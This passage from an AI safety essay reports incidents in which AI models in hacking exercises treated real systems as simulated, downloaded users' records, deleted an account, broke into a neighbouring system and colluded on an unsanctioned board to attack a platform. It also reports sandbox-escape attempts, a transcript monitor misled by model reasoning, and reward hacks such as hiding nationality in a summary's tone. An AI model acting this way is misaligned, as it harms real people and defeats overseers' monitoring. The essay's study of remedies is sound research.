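To check the model's account, researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 percent of the items probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its steps. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the program, the model acknowledged this in up to 88 percent of its answers,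 but by the time it published, about 1,300 steps later, it almost never did.

The researchers then edited the evidence and replayed the decision, as an investigator might do with the data-centre systems. When the signs that the internet was real were stronger, the model noted this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. But it went ahead in about 45 percent of replays either way. It always abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

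This pattern closely matches the legal line between recklessness and knowledge. Mythos 5 would proceed despite a serious risk of harming real people, but usually not once the harm was practically certain. It also responded to reminders to stay within the exercise, but only briefly. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

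It is less clear whether the model privately knew that the systems were real. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the researchers presented the question as a private note, and in 13 percent otherwise. Using interpretability tools, they found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 steps whose reasoning called the environment simulated. But these tools can produce false details. Anthropic considers the results only weakly suggestive and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

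Biased reasoning is a particular problem for a penalty calculated from the agent's own beliefs, because an agent that talks itself out of expecting harm also lowers its penalty. Such reasoning can also mislead human overseers and their software. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The system flagged about 50 percent of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1 percent when it could see the reasoning, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

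Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and recognized that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise covered it. It downloaded users' records and deleted an account. In replays, the model continued to engage the company's system in 69 percent of cases, and in 67 percent when given further evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access lowered the rate to 23 percent, with nearly all of those cases limited to reading, and a direct instruction from the operator lowered it to zero.

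In the other two incidents, neither model appears to have been trying to cause damage, and both would probably have done less if they had been able to stop. In one, the exercise shut down the machine that an experimental research model was targeting. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays from that point. When researchers added a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the model took it every time within four steps of losing its target. In the other incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the exercise prevented it.

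Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes for recent models and did not become more common as training went on. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website was fake. The website was in fact fake, because the training tasks used imitations. Anthropic suggests that models may have learned from this to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Although harmless in training, such a habit would be dangerous in deployment.

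Leaving out some of the training on impossible tasks probably contributed too. Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but released a version trained without them, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. It now regards this as a mistake. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 worst, a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

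### Rates in newer models

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported greater uncertainty because of the incidents. Its September review compared several models in simulated versions of the same situations. One was a hacking exercise that the model could not complete without going outside the permitted targets. Another was a set of ordinary programming tasks that the model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

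| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These figures are not comparable with the 0.3 percent for Mythos Preview, and they don't estimate how often such acts happen in normal use. The tasks were impossible by design, and the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. A model that can tell simulations from reality might behave better in a real system, but Mythos 5 had mistakenly stated the same belief with great confidence on the real internet.

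### Agents that wanted to know the score

OpenAI agents showed clearer signs of purpose in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

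The agents therefore probably broke in deliberately, to get information, and accepted or ignored any harm to Hugging Face. Ward and colleagues' account of intention suggests checking this by telling the agents the scoring rules at the start and seeing whether they still attack. If they did not, the information would have been their reason.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the same attack and ran eight of its released models through it. None attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking attacked it in 38 percent of runs. The simulated weaknesses were easy to exploit, so the difference reflects the models' tendency to attack rather than their skill.

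## Why a remedy for one case can worsen the other

Many of the agents in these incidents would have done less damage if they had understood the effects of their actions better or given more weight to what they did understand. The obvious remedies for accidents therefore add foresight or caution, but an agent also needs foresight to steer hurricanes deliberately.

### Remedies for accidents

Suppose the data-centre system can choose among n fan schedules that cool equally well. Each leads to different weather, with an independent 10 percent chance of sending a hurricane into a port. Without a forecast, a hurricane hits the port in 10 percent of seasons, whatever the system's goal. With perfect forecasts, a system trying to protect the port fails only if every schedule would send a hurricane there, which has probability 0.1ⁿ. A system trying to hit the port succeeds if at least one schedule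 would do so, which has probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Schedules to choose from | No forecast | Perfect forecast, careful | Perfect forecast, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50 | 10% | Almost 0% | 99.5% |

With two schedules, foresight prevents as many strikes in a careful system as it adds in a steering one. With ten, it prevents 10 strikes per hundred seasons in a careful system but adds 55 in a steering one, so it reduces expected strikes only if the chance that the system is steering is below about 15 percent. A careful system gets nearly all of its benefit from the second schedule. Designers who install an excellent weather model could therefore limit the system to a few schedules with little loss of safety.

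More deliberation has a similar drawback. Claude Mythos Preview acted destructively less often when it reasoned first, but the damage did not appear to serve its goals. A planner whose goal was to cause a hurricane could use the extra time to compare more schedules, which amounts to raising n.

Another remedy is to prefer steps that the agent can undo. *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* describes Box-Moving World, where an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it down is quicker but leaves it stuck forever, while pushing it sideways takes longer but lets the agent move it back. Filan wants the sideways push, and almost all published methods choose it. The same preference makes sense for a bank's ledger, where a backup can undo a careless clean-up script. It does little for the data centre, because the system can reset a vent but not the weather. If the rule applies only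 to the vents, the system can still steer the weather, but if it applies to the weather as well, it forbids all cooling.

The agent could also ask a person when it is unsure. Filan would accept this in the bread-making case, where the system might check before grinding the wheat. But a blind cooling system that understands chaos is always unsure where storms will go, so it would ask about every setting, and its operators wouldn't know either. A steering system with good forecasts is confident and would not ask. Requiring the system to ask whenever it predicts a large effect would be better, but designers would then have to define "large", which is the original problem with impact penalties.

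### Limiting the agent's model

The easiest way Krakovna saw out of the dilemma over butterfly effects was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions. Without the ability to predict storms, the agent couldn't steer them deliberately. Krakovna acknowledged that this would obviously make the agent less useful, and *General agents need world models* also notes that a model-based agent's performance is limited by the accuracy of its model. The restriction would also keep a careful system from preventing accidents it could otherwise have prevented. With ten schedules, the number of strikes under such a system would rise from almost none back to 10 per hundred seasons.

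The strongest objection to limiting how far ahead a system can forecast is that steering by repeated correction needs only short forecasts. A cooling system has a legitimate use for three-day forecasts because it must prepare for hot days, and three days is ample for a controller that corrects a storm's path daily. Limiting what the system observes would be safer. An outside forecasting service could send it tomorrow's expected temperature and nothing about distant storms. A cooling system would still work nearly as well, but a general-purpose assistant would be much less useful if it could observe so little.

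### Computing the penalty with the planner's own model

A penalty that relies on a weaker model than the planner's can miss a storm the planner steered. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* contains the same warning about whitelisting, which penalizes every change that isn't on an approved list.

Arbital's *Low impact* suggests defining impact over whatever models the AI can use. The same measure would apply whether the AI modeled the world as quantum fields or as a coarse grid of blocks, so designers could see it working early in development. If the planner predicts that a schedule will send storms toward factories, the penalty can use that prediction.

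But improving that model to prevent accidents makes this penalty worse at separating steering from ordinary cooling, as in the twenty-region example.

Sharing a model also fails if the penalty is calculated for a future that won't happen. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes an agent that builds a second agent. The penalty is calculated as if the first agent will follow some default policy for a while afterwards. The second agent is programmed to stay harmless while the first follows that policy, but it can do anything once the first departs from it. Building the second agent therefore incurs no penalty, even though the first then departs from the policy and frees it. In the data centre, the second agent could be a fan-control program that starts steering as soon as the main system issues an unusual command.

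Designers would want to test a penalty before relying on it. *Impact Measure Testing with Honey Pots and Myopia* proposes using an agent that cares only about the next k steps and offering it an enormous reward for something drastic, such as blowing up the moon. If the agent pursues the reward, the penalty has failed. To test whether the penalty prevents an agent from steering hurricanes, k would have to cover the weeks before landfall. A longer horizon also gives the agent more opportunity to do damage if the penalty fails, so it would be sensible to run that test in a simulator.

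### Removing the reward for using a channel

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a different approach. Designers mark part of the world as "delicate", which means that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. The agent then maximizes

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where a is its action and Z_ā is the delicate part as it would have been under a default action ā. The agent gets credit for what its action achieves by other routes and none for what it achieves through Z.

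Let Z be the hurricanes. In the earlier example, the steering schedule earned 8 points for direct cooling and 5 for the strike on industry, while the ordinary schedule earned 9 for direct cooling. Replacing the steered hurricanes with the default ones removes the 5 points, so the ordinary schedule wins 9 to 8. This works without any penalty weight.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a toy world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way, while the path-specific agent takes the long way. When the experimenters made one action in ten random, the path-specific agent sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path. The method therefore doesn't prevent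 incidental exploitation. A data-centre system trained like this would not send a hurricane towards the factories, but if one happened to hit them, the system would take advantage of the cooler years.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a simulated content recommender, treating users' preferences as the delicate part. The method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It couldn't stop the drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. The researchers therefore add a third condition, that the delicate part must be "stable", meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. The atmosphere meets this condition under blind cooling, but a bank's ledger doesn't, because careless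 edits are likely to damage it.

The method requires designers to identify the channel beforehand. If they mark only hurricanes as delicate, the system may look for a way to flood the factories with ordinary rain. They also have to estimate Z_ā, and experiments generally can't identify these effects over several steps without further assumptions. Chaos makes the estimate easier than usual, because designers can draw typical hurricanes from climate records, which don't depend on the fan schedule, without knowing which hurricanes would have happened.

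A more serious problem is that an agent that gets no credit for hurricanes also has no reason to avoid them. If it foresees that the best cooling schedule will send a hurricane through the port, it will run that schedule anyway. Designers could exclude hurricanes from the task score but still penalize real ones. That would discourage the agent from knowingly causing a strike, but it would also give the agent a reason to control the weather again, if only to return storms to the paths they would otherwise have taken.

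### Rewarding one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit that credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action on

r_now + r_approval

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. In the formal terms that Everitt and colleagues introduced, the agent has an incentive to control the current state and its rewards, and none to control later ones.

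The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Its graders checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests that bad code could pass. Under MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on good tests it had not seen.

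In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality labels, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the labels made little difference.

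The third was a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box goes in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Using the original team's released data, Heath (2026) confirmed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5 percent of cases, while MONA with ideal approval never did. The MONA agent did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned approximation. The best resulting agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. It was probably undertrained, because these runs used at most a few thousand training steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

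MONA can also remove some exploits that have already been reinforced. *MONA three month later*, an update from the original team, describes a grid-world experiment in which training with MONA stopped an agent from blocking the camera, which it already did when the training began.

In the data centre, a vent setting would earn no later credit for the cool years that follow a strike on industry, and an overseer who saw no reason for an odd pattern of vents would not approve it. The danger arises when approval depends on results. In the loan experiment, the hidden nationality signals returned when approval was based on what a frozen copy of the model went on to decide. The team therefore warns in its update against letting the overseer consult a highly accurate simulator and rate the future it shows. But an overseer would want such a simulator to prevent accidental hurricanes. If it showed a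 lower cooling bill in two years and no hurricane, the overseer might approve the steering schedule. It would probably be safer to use the simulator only to veto schedules, never to reward them.

Even when MONA works, it keeps the agent from learning good strategies that its overseers can't recognize as good. It also doesn't prevent hacks that produce reward within a single step. It removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model with other reasons to steer storms could still do so.

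### Inspecting the system

Filan was most hopeful about using transparency techniques to tell when a system is deliberately optimizing a part of the world it should ignore. Operators could then let a system that merely knows about hurricanes keep running, but stop one that chooses schedules for their effect on hurricanes. In principle, this distinguishes deliberate steering from incidental disturbance better than any measure of their effects.

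Filan thought that inspecting a machine's internals this way might take several philosophical advances. One concerns reference, or what makes a pattern inside a machine about hurricanes rather than something that usually accompanies them, such as low pressure. Another concerns optimization, since an inspector needs to know how selecting an outcome differs from predicting it. This matters in practice, because patterns that Anthropic's researchers had labelled as guilt were active during a harmless workaround.

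A less ambitious approach is to store what an agent learns in a readable form. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had one language model repeatedly rewrite another's standing instructions, keeping versions that earned more reward. They used three artificial tasks with faulty rewards, including one that rewarded agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. Instructions that led to frequent hacking often described the hack explicitly. Models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the hacking instructions reduced hacking and improved performance on the intended goal.

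The three hacks were simple, and in the main experiments the model that did the deleting had been told which one to look for. Reinforcement learning also outperforms this method on some tasks. Still, running the method in the data centre's simulator might show which behaviour the reward encourages before anyone trains the real controller. If the model that wrote the instructions had only the information that opening the eastern vents when pressure falls earned reward, the instructions might say to do so without mentioning hurricanes. An inspector would then have to work out why it earned reward.

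Inspecting a system for deliberate steering finds nothing if the system disturbs the weather without an aim. If developers train against the inspection results, they can also make deliberate steering harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The loan model hid information even without that pressure. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone.

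### Nayebi's corrigible agent

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, have little impact, and do its task. They are weighted so that no gain on the task can justify a loss on the others. Nayebi proves that, under stated assumptions, the chance of a violation stays bounded even if the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly.

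The low-impact term extends Turner's attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. It penalizes

D = (1/k) · Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

where the uᵢ are k auxiliary goals, b is what the agent currently believes about the world, and b′ is what it expects to believe one step after acting. Because D compares averages, a blind system can relocate hurricanes without penalty, as it should.

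Whether D catches steering depends on the auxiliary goals, which Nayebi does not specify. If each goal concerns whether a hurricane is over a region at this moment, the next fan setting changes nothing within one step, so steering incurs no penalty. If each goal concerns the region's odds for the whole season, steering is penalized, but only slightly at each step. Shifting each region's odds by 0.4 through six weeks of hourly settings incurs a penalty of about 0.0004 an hour. For a task score between −1 and 1, the weight on impact would have to be about 5,000 times the weight on the task to rule out actions with a penalty that small. With a weight that large, a good forecaster would probably never cool the building.

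In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of this work, Nayebi tells a commenter that the term is a one-step reversibility check, not an estimate of long-run impact. It therefore can't be expected to distinguish storms an agent deliberately steered from storms it caused by accident.

The requirement to wait for approval offers more protection, since a person would have to accept the steering schedule. But the system could propose its vent settings truthfully without mentioning hurricanes, because the truthfulness term covers only what it says. The off switch helps most against steering by repeated correction, which stops when the system is shut down, but it can't undo an earlier nudge that has already redirected a storm.

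### The remedies applied to the data centre

| Remedy | Steering | Blind disturbance | Reinforced exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better world model | Makes aiming easier | Lets a careful system spare the port | No effect unless the controller uses the model |
| More deliberation | Allows a wider search | Helps if the system has evidence of risk | No effect on a controller that doesn't deliberate |
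| Reversible steps | Allows it or forbids all cooling | Allows it or forbids all cooling | Allows it or forbids all cooling |
| Asking when uncertain | A confident system doesn't ask | The system asks constantly, to no purpose | The controller has no estimate to doubt |
| Limited world model | Stops single pushes, may allow repeated correction | Prevents the system from sparing the port | Little effect |
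| Penalty from the planner's model | Deters it if the target is on the list | Free until forecasts become good | No planning model to use |
| Path-specific objective | Removes the gain from hurricanes | No change | Training gives no credit for hurricanes |
| MONA | Removes delayed credit unless approval follows results | No change | Stops reinforcing it and may train it out |
| Inspection | Could reveal the aim | No aim to find | May reveal the habit but not why it pays |
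| Nayebi's proposal | Needs approval, and the impact term may miss it | Needs approval, with no impact charge | Needs approval if the controller follows the scheme |

The table's entries for steering rest on very limited tests. Researchers have tested path-specific objectives in a toy world and a simulated recommender, MONA in a grid world and a pair of two-step language tasks, and Biddulph and Carroll's method in three artificial language tasks. Nayebi's paper contains theorems but no experiments. None of the tests involved a chaotic system, so only argument supports applying these mechanisms to the data centre, as the table does.
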